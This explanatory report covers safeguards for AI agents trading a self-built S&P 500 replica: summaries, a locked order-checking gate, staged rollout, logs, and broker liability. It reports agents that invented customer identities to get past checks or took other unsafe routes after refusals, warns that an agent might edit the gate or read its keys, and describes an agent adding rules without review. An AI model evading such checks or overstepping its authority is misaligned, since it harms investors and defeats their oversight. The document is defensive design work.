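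Approval stops mistakes that a person can see. Most investors would notice a request to sell their whole Apple holding, or to buy a company they had chosen to exclude. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users may only have preferred another approach, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to a long series of small steps. Inskip ranks Interactive Brokers first partly because its default mode makes the customer submit each order. She would rather an AI mistake result in "a deleted draft instead of a filled order".

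Supporters of unattended trading can point out that people also make mistakes, as Citigroup's trader did, and forget to rebalance. Vibe Trade's developer built it because he kept forgetting. If about 20 companies a year enter the S&P 500, a replica that nobody updates for five years will be missing roughly 100 of the index's 500 members. Public and Interactive Brokers already offer optional unattended modes.

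Anthropic's data also give some support to automated checks. Among Claude Code sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work, so the mode may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA's Greg Ruppert lists agents that act without human validation and approval among the risks for brokerage firms.

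Forgetfulness is a better reason than speed to let an agent trade an index replica without approval, because a small index change can wait a day. But the agent can keep the investor from forgetting while still leaving approval to them, by preparing the list of trades on schedule and sending a reminder to review it.

### Making approval of 500 orders meaningful

Nobody can review 500 order tickets with equal care, so it is better to approve the list as a whole, using a one-page summary that an ordinary program produces from the actual orders. If the agent writes the summary, it may describe the orders it planned rather than the ones on the list.

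Suppose the list is for the first purchase of the 100,000-dollar replica. One order is for 16 shares at 50 dollars instead of 1.6, so it costs 800 dollars instead of 80. The summary could look like this:

| | Order list | Independent calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of orders | 500 purchases, 0 sales | 500 purchases, 0 sales |
| Total cost | 100,720 dollars | 100,000 dollars |
| Largest order | Apple, 6,000 dollars | Apple, 6,000 dollars |
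| Largest order relative to its target | 10 times the target | Equal to the target |
| Orders that don't match | 1 | |

A user can tell from the total that something is wrong, unless another order happens to be 720 dollars too small. The mistake might not stand out in a list of the largest orders, because 800 dollars is a normal purchase for a company with a weight of 0.8%. Sorting the orders by size relative to target puts the mistake at the top.

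For later rebalancings, the summary should show the largest changes to existing holdings, total sales and the estimated taxable gain. It should also list exceptions, such as companies entering or leaving the index, stocks with a recent split, and purchases that could cause a wash sale.

The exceptions need to be in order of importance. The PRA describes an earlier incident at Citigroup, in May 2018, when the monitoring system didn't rank its alerts by size. Staff missed one of a pair of large orders until it was too late, and the bank lost $2.7 million. The list should also be short. If a program finds 711 exceptions, it should reject the whole list rather than display them all with a button to continue.

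The independent calculation should use different data as well as a different program, because two programs that read the same faulty file will produce the same wrong answer. For example, one program could start from index weights and the other from a fund's share counts. Asking the same model to check its own list is an even weaker test, because it may repeat its mistake or generate a justification for it.

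The investor can also write down what they expect before opening the summary. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when they had to make their own decision first. For the December index change, the note might read "two sales, two purchases, less than 300 dollars in total". After writing that, the investor will find it hard to overlook a list of 40 orders.

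*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends adding friction to keep people engaged and having them regularly do the task without AI. The program could require the investor to type the total cost instead of clicking "OK", and the investor could work out one small index change by hand each year.

If one of 500 orders doesn't match the independent calculation and the investor can't explain why, the investor can hold back that order and release the rest. If 50 don't match, the data are probably wrong, and the investor should hold back the whole list.

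## Checks that do not depend on the model

A person reviewing orders can get tired, and nobody reviews them when an agent trades unattended. Software can compare every order with its target. In the design described here, the agent proposes a rebalancing, a tested program calculates the orders, and a separate program that the agent cannot change, called the gate, accepts or refuses them before they reach the broker.

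### Propose, calculate, check

The agent reads S&P's notices, chooses the index file and points out anything unusual, such as a merger about to close. The order program applies the formulas to that file and the account's holdings, and saves the resulting list of orders. The agent then sends its orders to the gate, which compares them with the saved list and with the broker's figures.

The safest method is for the agent to send only the name of the saved list, so that it never retypes a number. Many agents instead write out each order as a tool call, so the gate should check the orders themselves.

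Magzimof's *We built a trading bot in two hours* describes a home-made check that a married couple uses when trading at Charles Schwab. Claude proposes a trade in a group chat, a Python program checks it against fixed limits, and the confirm button appears only if the trade passes. One limit is $250,000 per order, two and a half times the value of the whole example replica. An investor copying an index can set much tighter limits, because each stock has one correct order.

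### Nine checks in running order

The gate runs these checks on the whole list before it sends the first order. The percentages and dollar amounts are illustrative.

```
1 symbol:   in today's index file, or a sale of a stock held   else STOP
2 sale:     shares <= shares held - shares in open sales       else STOP
3 size:     total for each stock within 2% or 5 dollars
            (the larger) of the calculated order               else STOP
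4 price:    limit within 1% of a quote under 60 seconds old    else SKIP
5 cash:     purchases <= cash + planned sales - reserve        else STOP
6 turnover: purchases + sales <= cap for this task             else STOP
7 repeat:   identifier is new, no open order for the stock     else STOP
8 tax:      no purchase of a stock sold at a loss
            in the past 30 days                                else SKIP
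9 result:   holdings + cash = account value, and each weight
            is near its target (except skipped orders)         else STOP
```

Check 1 allows sales of stocks outside the index file so the investor can sell shares in a company that has left the index. Check 2 prevents short sales.

Check 3 adds up all the orders for a stock because a large order can otherwise pass as several smaller ones. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gate that refuses an order for 60 units but accepts six orders for 10 each. The 5-dollar allowance permits harmless rounding, such as buying 24 dollars of NVR instead of 26.50. If all 500 purchases were 5 dollars too large, the excess would total 2,500 dollars, and check 5 would catch it.

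The gate repeats checks 4 and 5 just before each batch, this time counting only the buying power the broker reports. Checks 7 and 8 use the order identifiers and the lot ledger described earlier. Only check 9 detects missing orders, for example when the agent submits 312 of 500 purchases.

The turnover cap has to change with the task. The first purchase needs a cap of 100,000 dollars, but 1,000 is plenty for the December index change, so the investor must remember to lower the cap after the first purchase. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* covers this problem at brokers and includes a process for returning temporarily raised limits to their original values. Citigroup raised the threshold of an important control when markets became volatile early in the COVID pandemic, and the FCA found that it failed to review whether the new level worked.

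Several of the checks resemble rules for professionals. The SEC requires US brokers to have controls that reject apparent duplicates and orders of an unreasonable price or size. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires firms that trade by algorithm to set price limits and maximum order values. But a broker can't run check 3, because it doesn't know how much of each stock the customer is trying to hold.

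### When to stop the list and when to skip an order

The gate should stop the whole list when a failure suggests that the data or the agent's copy of the orders is wrong, because the other orders may contain the same fault. One order of the wrong size could be an isolated mistake or the first sign that the agent read the wrong column, and the gate can't distinguish between the two. The investor can look into it and then release the remaining orders.

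If a stock's price has moved or its repurchase is blocked, the gate can skip that order and send the rest, because the problem affects only that stock. At the same 30% volatility as before, leaving out an $80 purchase for a week typically moves the replica about $3 away from the index. If a skipped order is a sale, the gate has to repeat the cash check, because some purchases may have depended on the proceeds. If it skips more than about ten of 500 orders, something more general is probably wrong, and the gate should stop the whole list.

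A check that can't run should count as failed. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that has managed a simulated brokerage account since August 2026. Its price feed once supplied a previous closing price that wasn't a valid number, and the program's checks caught it. This fault is easy to miss because in most programming languages any "greater than" or "less than" comparison with such a value is false. A rule written as "refuse if the gap is more than 1%" would let the order through, while "accept only if the gap is at most 1%" would stop it.

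Zhang's system puts no value limit on closing an options position, since closing reduces risk. A self-built index portfolio needs limits on sales as well as purchases, because a mistaken sale can create a tax bill that buying the stock back doesn't remove.

### 180 dollars entered as 180 shares

Suppose the order program calculates that the replica needs 180 dollars of a stock priced at 50 dollars, or 3.6 shares. The agent enters 180 as the number of shares, so the order is for 9,000 dollars.

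| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Broker's cap of 10,000 dollars | Passes, at 9,000 |
| Broker's cap of 1,000 shares | Passes, at 180 |
| Symbol is in the index file | Passes |
| Size matches the calculated order | Fails, at 50 times the calculated 3.6 shares |

The gate stops the list at the fourth line. Without that comparison, the result would depend on the task. In a routine rebalancing, the 1,000-dollar turnover cap would stop the order. During the first purchase, the full list would cost 108,820 dollars and fail the cash check, but a gate that checked only one order at a time would approve the oversized order because the account would hold 100,000 dollars. The stock would then make up 9% of the replica instead of 0.18%, and too little cash would remain for the last purchases.

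Lowering the broker's cap helps, but not with small targets. If the target is 9 dollars and the agent enters 9 shares, the order comes to 450 dollars and passes a 500-dollar cap. The size comparison catches this mistake and also the opposite one, in which the agent enters a share count of 3.6 in the dollar field and buys 0.072 of a share. A cap can't catch the second mistake because it makes the order too small.

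Citigroup capped each stock in a basket at 2 billion dollars. The mistaken 444-billion-dollar basket averaged about 1.3 billion per stock, below the cap, and orders worth about 196 billion got past the hard blocks. The basket the trader meant to sell averaged about 166,000 dollars per stock. According to the PRA, Citigroup later lowered the cap to 250 million.

### A wrong index file that passes every check

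Suppose a data provider puts today's date on last quarter's weights. The file lists the right 500 companies and its weights add up to 100%, but it gives Apple 7% instead of 6%. The order program calculates a first Apple purchase of $7,000, and the agent copies it correctly.

All nine checks pass. The symbol is in the file, the size matches the calculation, the price is current and there is enough cash. The final weights also match their targets, because the targets came from the same file. The investor ends up with 1,000 dollars too much Apple stock and, after a year, is typically about 300 dollars ahead of or behind the index.

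The comparison with another fund's holdings described earlier can catch this if the order program stops whenever a weight differs by more than, say, 0.1 percentage points. If both files come from the same faulty source, the investor may notice the mistake only months later, when comparing the replica's return with the index's.

The turnover cap gives some protection after the first purchase. Buying 1,000 dollars of Apple and selling 1,000 dollars of other stocks would exceed a 1,000-dollar cap. An error of 0.3 percentage points would still stay under the cap, because it would cause only 600 dollars of trades.

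### Keeping the keys and the code away from the agent

An agent can bypass the gate if it holds the broker's trading key, or if it is connected to the broker's own MCP server with the order tools switched on. The gate should therefore hold the only trading key, and the agent should either have a read-only connection or receive account data from the order program.

An agent that writes and runs code needs further restrictions. If it runs under the investor's login on the same computer as the gate, it can probably open the gate's files, raise a limit or read the key. It might do this while trying to fix an error. The investor can run the gate under a separate user account or on another computer, and allow the agent only to submit a list and read the reply. In Zhang's system, only a person can change the trading caps and keys.

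The gate also has to get its facts from a source other than the model. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate that reads the current state from the underlying database, so a model can't satisfy a rule by writing that the customer has agreed. They proved mathematically that the gate allows only actions that meet its written rules. This protection works only if the data are correct and every action with consequences passes through the gate.

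In Magzimof's chat, the bot once answered a question about Meta from its training data because its login to Schwab had expired. If a gate accepted the agent's figure for the share price, it could compare a limit price with a price from the model's training data.

The rule in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) similarly requires US brokers to keep their risk controls under their own direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions.

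If a person also approves the list, the approval should reach the gate by a route the agent can't use, such as a separate app on the investor's phone. Wang and Saxena recommend tying the approval to a fingerprint computed from the order's contents. If the agent then changes 3.6 shares to 180, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gate rejects the order.

### Tests with and without gates

Researchers have compared the same agents with and without gates, mostly in customer service. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested an agent that handled airline bookings. The agent's tools would carry out any correctly written request, even one that broke the airline's rules. In 78% of the agent's failures, the final booking data were wrong but no tool had reported an error.

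Four coded checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers didn't repeat that test. The checks helped because a forbidden change often made the task impossible.

One of the checks blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly, but another blocked 42 baggage changes and only two of them correctly. An investor should therefore review the orders that a new check blocks for a few weeks. If it keeps blocking correct orders, the investor will start overriding it out of habit.

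Sankar and colleagues tested five open models on similar tasks. The models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without a gate and none with one. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate only refused, and to 70.9% when it also gave the reason. So it makes sense for a replica's gate to reply "180 shares requested, 3.6 calculated" instead of just "rejected".

Nandi and colleagues ran a test that is closer to trading. Two Claude models worked in a simulated market, and one task was to offer to buy and sell the same stock at the same time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accidentally traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30, and a gate reduced it to none.

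The gate also reduced Sonnet's completed trading by about 15%. Only 16 of the gate's 89 refusals were for orders that would have traded against the agent's own orders, while 63 came from a rule limiting how many different prices the agent could quote. In a simpler task, buying a set amount of one stock, neither model broke a conduct rule. A replica uses this simpler kind of order, so checks designed for other kinds of trading may only obstruct its trades.

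Blocking unsafe actions doesn't guarantee good results. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites tests in which a system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. Even so, in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented customer identities to get past a check, or found another unsafe route after a refusal. In the replica design, the correct order is already in the saved list and a serious failure ends the run, so the agent has less reason to try to bypass a check.

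### Using a second model as the checker

An investor could ask another model to review the orders instead of writing a gate. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, measured how well two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5, did this kind of review. The models received records of trading decisions and tool use, along with four rules for each kind of record. Each case came in three versions, with zero, one or two violations. One trading violation was approving a 56% weight for a stock when the cap was 35%.

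| Result | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records in which it reported a violation | 98 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Records with two violations that it got exactly right | 21 of 100 | 7 of 100 |

Adding a second violation also made the models find the first less often in five of six comparisons. The median change was a drop of about 27 percentage points. A faulty order list could easily contain two problems, such as an old weight and a duplicate order.

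In an older set of tasks, telling the models which rule to check raised the share of violations they found from 30% to 83% for DeepSeek and from 32% to 93% for GLM-5, though Xue didn't report false alarms for this test. But once an investor can name the rule that precisely, a program can usually apply it without error. Xue used ordinary programs to establish the correct answers. The study tested two models on artificial records, and stronger models may do better.

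Xue also paired simulated trading runs that started from the same prompt. The two runs made the same decisions throughout in only 19.8% of 450 pairs, and every matching pair came from a model that hardly traded. The runs in a pair had different trading conditions, but most pairs that diverged did so in the first reply. A replica should produce the same order list whenever it is given the same data.

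A model can still help write the gate. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) points out that using a model to turn written policies into limits adds unpredictability to a part of the system that should behave the same way every time. The investor can avoid this by having the model write the code once, testing it and then locking the file.

### Four stages before trading the full account

The investor can give the agent more freedom in stages, each with a condition that it has to meet first. The numbers are illustrative.

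| Stage | What the agent can do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read the account and prepare lists | On 20 trading days, the list matches a second calculation and the positions add up to the broker's total |
| Paper account | Send simulated orders through the gate | A 500-stock purchase and a deliberately interrupted list leave no unexplained differences, and the gate refuses 20 planted bad orders |
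| Drafts | Prepare real orders for the investor to submit | 50 drafts in a row need no correction, including an index change and a sale from a chosen tax lot |
| Small account | Send real orders through the gate, with 5,000 dollars and no margin | 100 orders over at least three months, with no refusals for size and no unexplained differences |

Inskip reports that Webull has a read-only mode that turns off its trading tools. This mode suits the first stage. In the paper stage, the investor should test the whole chain from index file to filled order. According to the PRA, Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and so missed the chance to find gaps between them.

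The planted orders should include the 180-share mistake, a sale larger than the holding, a repeat of a filled order and a list with half its purchases missing. Each should fail the check meant for it. If the gate rejects the oversized sale only because turnover is too high, check 2 may not work.

In the small account, 100 large companies would average 50 dollars each, and the investor could lose at most 5,000 dollars. If the gate refuses an order because its size is wrong, that counts against the agent even though the order did no damage. Even after 50 or 100 correct orders, the agent's real error rate could still be several percent, so the gate and its caps should stay in place when the agent moves to the full account.

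The agent should go back to the paper stage whenever there is an unexplained difference, a new model, or a change to the order program or the broker's tools.

### Logs and a stop command

The gate should write the log and store it where the agent can read it but not edit it. For each run, the log should include the index file, the calculated list, the agent's orders, the result of every check and the broker's replies. If the investor overrides a refusal, the log should also include the reason.

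An order log should have separate fields for "sent", "accepted by the broker" and "filled", and should record an order as accepted only when the broker supplies an order number. In one case in Zhang's records, the broker returned a reply marked as successful but without an order number, and the system recorded the order as submitted although no trade existed. In another, the screen showed the time of submission as the time of the trade, which misled the operator for 17 hours.

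The European Commission requires algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unfilled orders immediately. An investor can build a simpler version into the gate with a single command that blocks all new orders and then cancels the open ones. This command should work even when the AI application is down.

The investor can test the stop command in a few minutes in a paper account. They start a 500-order purchase, give the command after about 100 orders, and check in the broker's own app that no more arrive and none remain open. Magzimof has tested his automatic stops only in development and says he doesn't know how they would behave in a crash. Firms covered by the European rules have to test their continuity arrangements every year, which is a reasonable interval for an investor too.

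An index replica should lose 10% when the index does, so a 10% daily loss, which stops trading in Magzimof's program, would be the wrong trigger for it. The gap between the replica's daily return and the index's is more informative. In Alpaca's 2018 data this gap was typically about 0.04 percentage points, so a gap of half a point would be a strong sign that something had gone wrong.

### Why not just run a script?

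If one program calculates the orders and another checks them, on most days the computer could run both on a schedule without any AI. An investor who wants a plain copy of the index and doesn't mind reading S&P's notices can do without the agent and avoid its subscription cost and its mistakes.

The agent is useful in cases a script wasn't written to handle. For example, a script would have stopped at the missing ticker in S&P's September table, while an agent could find Everpure's announcement, see that the ticker is P and propose the correction. An agent can also work out why a check failed, draft the entry for a spin-off, or turn "leave out my employer" into a setting for the investor to confirm.

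An agent may also find mistakes in the rules themselves. One strategy in Zhang's system allowed further purchases only while a stock's weight was "less than 12", meaning 12%. The program stored weights as decimals, so 12 meant 1,200% and the limit never applied. A script would have kept running without an error message, but the agent noticed the mistake during its nightly review, and the operator approved the correction.

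The agent's other suggestions needed more scrutiny. During five weeks in which it could change its strategies without approval, the automatic checks rejected none of its 56 revisions. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, typically after about eight days. The operator may have removed some for unrelated reasons, but an investor replicating an index doesn't need to risk unreviewed changes, since a change to the portfolio's settings can wait until the investor has read it.

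## Who bears the loss when the agent is wrong

Suppose an investor has no gate, and the agent enters a $180 order as 180 shares, as in the earlier example. The order fills at $50 a share, so the investor owns 180 shares instead of 3.6. By the time the investor notices, the price has fallen to $48, and selling the extra 176.4 shares loses about $353. If the investor complains, the broker will probably refuse to pay, and its terms support the refusal. US regulators haven't said whether those terms decide who bears the loss.

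The investor shouldn't keep the extra shares while waiting for an answer. They cost 8,820 dollars, and at the 30% volatility assumed earlier, a holding of that size typically gains or loses about 370 dollars in a week.

### Why the trade stands

A broker can try to cancel an order that hasn't filled. Once it has filled, someone else has sold the shares and is entitled to the money. US exchanges can cancel a completed trade as "clearly erroneous", but generally only if it took place far from the market price. The broker has to request a review, normally within 30 minutes. A trade at the market price doesn't qualify, even if the buyer ordered 50 times the intended quantity.

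Most of the mistakes an index investor's agent can make involve buying the wrong amount, the wrong stock or the same stock twice, but at a fair price.

### What the brokers' terms say

| Broker | What it tells customers |
|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer assumes all risk for orders the agent places |
| Public | The customer alone is responsible for judging whether a strategy is suitable and for checking the instructions |
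| Webull | The tools come "as is", and the customer alone is responsible for checking every order before it executes |
| Interactive Brokers | It doesn't control the AI platforms, and a linked AI provider may have full control of the account |

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* states that when a customer uses an agent to place orders, "all investment decisions are yours". In *Put institutional power to work*, the company adds that it doesn't "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents and isn't responsible for losses from their decisions. The wording covers any order the agent places, so it seems to include one caused by a stranger's planted instruction.

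This section takes Public's and Webull's terms from Finder's risk guide, *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* Webull's terms are hard to comply with on its local server because the server lets the agent send orders without confirmation. Public's terms hold the customer responsible even in its Agentic Brokerage, which uses Public's own agent.

An investor has a better case if the broker's own system failed, for example if a hosted Webull server sent an order without the promised confirmation, or a Robinhood agent somehow traded in the customer's main account. The investor could then argue that the broker didn't do what it said it would. Knight Capital bore its 2012 loss because the fault was in its own router.

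The records determine which kind of case it is. According to Finder's *What happens to your money*, Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. The broker's order record will show a request for 180 shares, but only the investor's own log can show that the order program calculated 3.6. If the log proves that the agent made the mistake, however, the loss falls under the clause that makes the customer responsible.

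If the broker rejects the complaint, the investor can take it to arbitration run by FINRA. Most US brokerage agreements require arbitration instead of a lawsuit. For a loss of $353, arbitration may not be worth the fee and effort.

### SIPC covers missing assets

Brokers' websites often mention membership of the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which protects customers when a brokerage firm fails and their assets are missing. SIPC covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 for cash. It doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value or losses from bad advice.

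If the broker went bankrupt and $8,820 of the investor's shares were missing, SIPC would work to restore them. In the example, the broker is solvent and all 180 shares are in the account, so SIPC has nothing to replace. Some investors probably expect more protection than this, judging by the FCA's survey.

### What the AI company accepts

The investor could instead seek compensation from the company behind the model, but AI companies also limit what they will pay. For example, OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at 100 dollars or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was larger. A customer paying 20 dollars a month could therefore recover at most 240 dollars, and would first have to show that OpenAI was liable. Companies often revise these terms, so the relevant version is the one in force on the day of the trade.

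Robinhood's terms also make the customer assume the risk of anything an AI provider does with the account data.

### The market access rule

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to US brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give it to customers. These brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition.

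The rule protects the market and the broker from orders that could do serious damage or that a customer couldn't pay for. The broker sets the thresholds, and a sensible threshold for a large broker is far too high for one household. A $9,000 order in an account with $100,000 of cash is unremarkable. Even if the agent put all $100,000 into a single stock, the account could pay for it, and some customers place such orders on purpose.

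Brokers also struggle to recognise duplicate orders. If the agent restarts an interrupted list of orders and buys 200 dollars of a stock again, the broker sees two small purchases an hour apart, as it would if a customer were adding money in stages.

The SEC can fine a broker for breaking the rule, as it did when it fined Knight $12 million, but the fine goes to the government and doesn't compensate customers.

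### When advice duties apply

The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in an ordinary investor's best interest when recommending a stock or strategy to them. In a self-directed account, the customer makes the decisions and the broker normally recommends nothing, so this duty generally doesn't apply. Robinhood classifies its agent accounts as self-directed. It offers its managed portfolios through a separate company registered with the SEC as an investment adviser, and advisers owe their clients a duty of care and loyalty.

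An agent that picks stocks doesn't fit either category well. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an article by lawyers at the US firm Husch Blackwell, describes it as unsettled whether a system that recommends or makes trades for a customer is giving "investment advice" in the legal sense. If it is, someone has to be the adviser, and that could be the agent's developer, the platform that runs it or a firm that licenses it to users. The lawyers expect that the SEC may decide this case by case, with years of litigation.

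In auto-trading, an older and partly comparable service, a third party sends trading instructions straight to an investor's brokerage account for immediate execution. FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* notes that registered advisers may offer this service and warns about unregistered providers. An AI agent sends orders in much the same way, but the customer writes the agent's instructions, and the AI company sells a general-purpose tool.

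An investor has a weak claim of bad advice when the agent only copies an index, because the agent has little to decide. If it enters 180 in the wrong field, for example, it has made a clerical error. The investor would have a stronger claim if the loss came from a choice that required judgement, such as replacing Coca-Cola with PepsiCo or selecting 100 stocks to represent all 500 in the index.

The lawyers read Robinhood's phrase about assuming all risk as suggesting that the customer is also responsible if the agent breaks the law. But they note that some offences depend on intent, such as spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade. If an agent did this on its own, it is unclear whether anyone had the intent the law requires.

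### What regulators have said

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report of 9 December 2025, according to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). One risk listed in the report's chapter *GenAI* is that an agent may act beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority", which describes the 180-share order well. However, the chapter's recommendations are for "firms exploring and developing AI agents" and cover how a firm supervises its own systems.

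In January 2026 Ruppert published observations from FINRA's talks with brokerage firms about their agents. He listed six types of agent, including those that devise and execute trading strategies. His post covers only the firms' own use of agents, and he wrote that it creates no new requirements.

FINRA published its annual oversight report on 7 December 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), the suggested practices include keeping agents away from "trading, payment or account-modification systems", logging their activity in detail and making clear who can shut them down. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

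FINRA's advice about trading systems most likely concerns agents that brokerage firms run themselves, since it is addressed to those firms as part of their compliance planning. It is probably not a warning against the agent access that the brokers in this report now sell. It still matters to investors, because FINRA suggests that firms with compliance departments keep their own agents out of trading systems, while several of those firms let customers' agents in.

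The SEC's position is similarly incomplete. Speaking in his own name as SEC chairman, Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026) that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". His statement covers an agent that a broker builds and runs, such as Public's. It is much less clear who has deployed the agent when the broker supplies the account, an AI company supplies the model and the customer connects them.

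Foster and Sherman (2026) put this to the SEC in a letter of 23 June, signed with other Democrats in the House of Representatives. They asked 13 questions and wanted answers by 31 July. Three of them bear directly on the investor's complaint:

- Does a customer's choice to use an outside agent reduce any of the broker's legal duties?
- What liability do AI developers have when their agents trade for ordinary investors?
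- Has the SEC required or recommended safeguards such as order-size limits, trade approval or a process for customer disputes?

*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reports that the SEC had published no reply to the letter by 13 August. None appears to have followed. The post points out that this isn't unusual, because the SEC doesn't have to answer such a letter, the signatories were in the minority party, and agencies sometimes reply late or in private.

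Regulators elsewhere have so far put the subject on their agendas. Finder reports that Australia's securities regulator named AI agents as a systemic risk in its 2026 outlook, and that IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, included them in its work programme for the year.

### Should brokers share the loss?

One argument for leaving the loss with the customer is that the customer chose the agent, wrote the instruction and decided whether to approve each order. Only the customer knew that the target was 3.6 shares. Investors have connected their own trading programs to brokers on similar terms for years, and few people would expect a broker to pay for a bug in a customer's spreadsheet.

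Compensation would also let customers keep the gains from an agent's mistakes while the broker covered the losses. If the price had risen from 50 to 52 dollars, the same mistake would have made about 353 dollars for the investor, who would have had no reason to report it. The broker would therefore lose money even if the gains and losses balanced out, and it would have to charge for the connection or close it.

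The argument for sharing the loss is that brokers promote agent trading as well as allow it. Robinhood advertises going "from idea to agent in seconds" and describes a coming feature as "Your team that never sleeps". About 200,000 of its customers have opened agent accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion in them, according to company figures reported by Finder. In its disclosures, Robinhood warns that agents may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", then makes the customer responsible for monitoring them. A broker that earns money from this trading and knows agents can be hard to control is well placed to add safeguards, and a cap on order size costs it very little.

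Robinhood describes agents as third-party tools. That is accurate when an investor connects Claude from a desktop computer, but less convincing for the agent inside Robinhood's own app, where Robinhood offers the choice of models and supplies the tools. Robinhood's older assistant avoids most of this problem because, under the *Cortex Agreement*, it fills in the order and the customer reviews the price and quantity before submitting it.

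US law voids contract terms that waive a broker's duties under securities law. Contract terms therefore matter most where the broker has no such duty, and nobody has yet established which duties a broker has when customers trade through their own AI agents.

One way to divide the loss would be to require every broker to enforce an order cap set by the customer, and to cover the loss when an order exceeds it. An investor would then have a claim over the 9,000-dollar order only if they had set a lower cap, such as 500 dollars. The broker would pay only for failures of its own software, so customers couldn't use the rule to insure their trades. The rule wouldn't help an investor whose agent bought 450 dollars of a stock instead of 9 dollars, because that order is under the 500-dollar cap.
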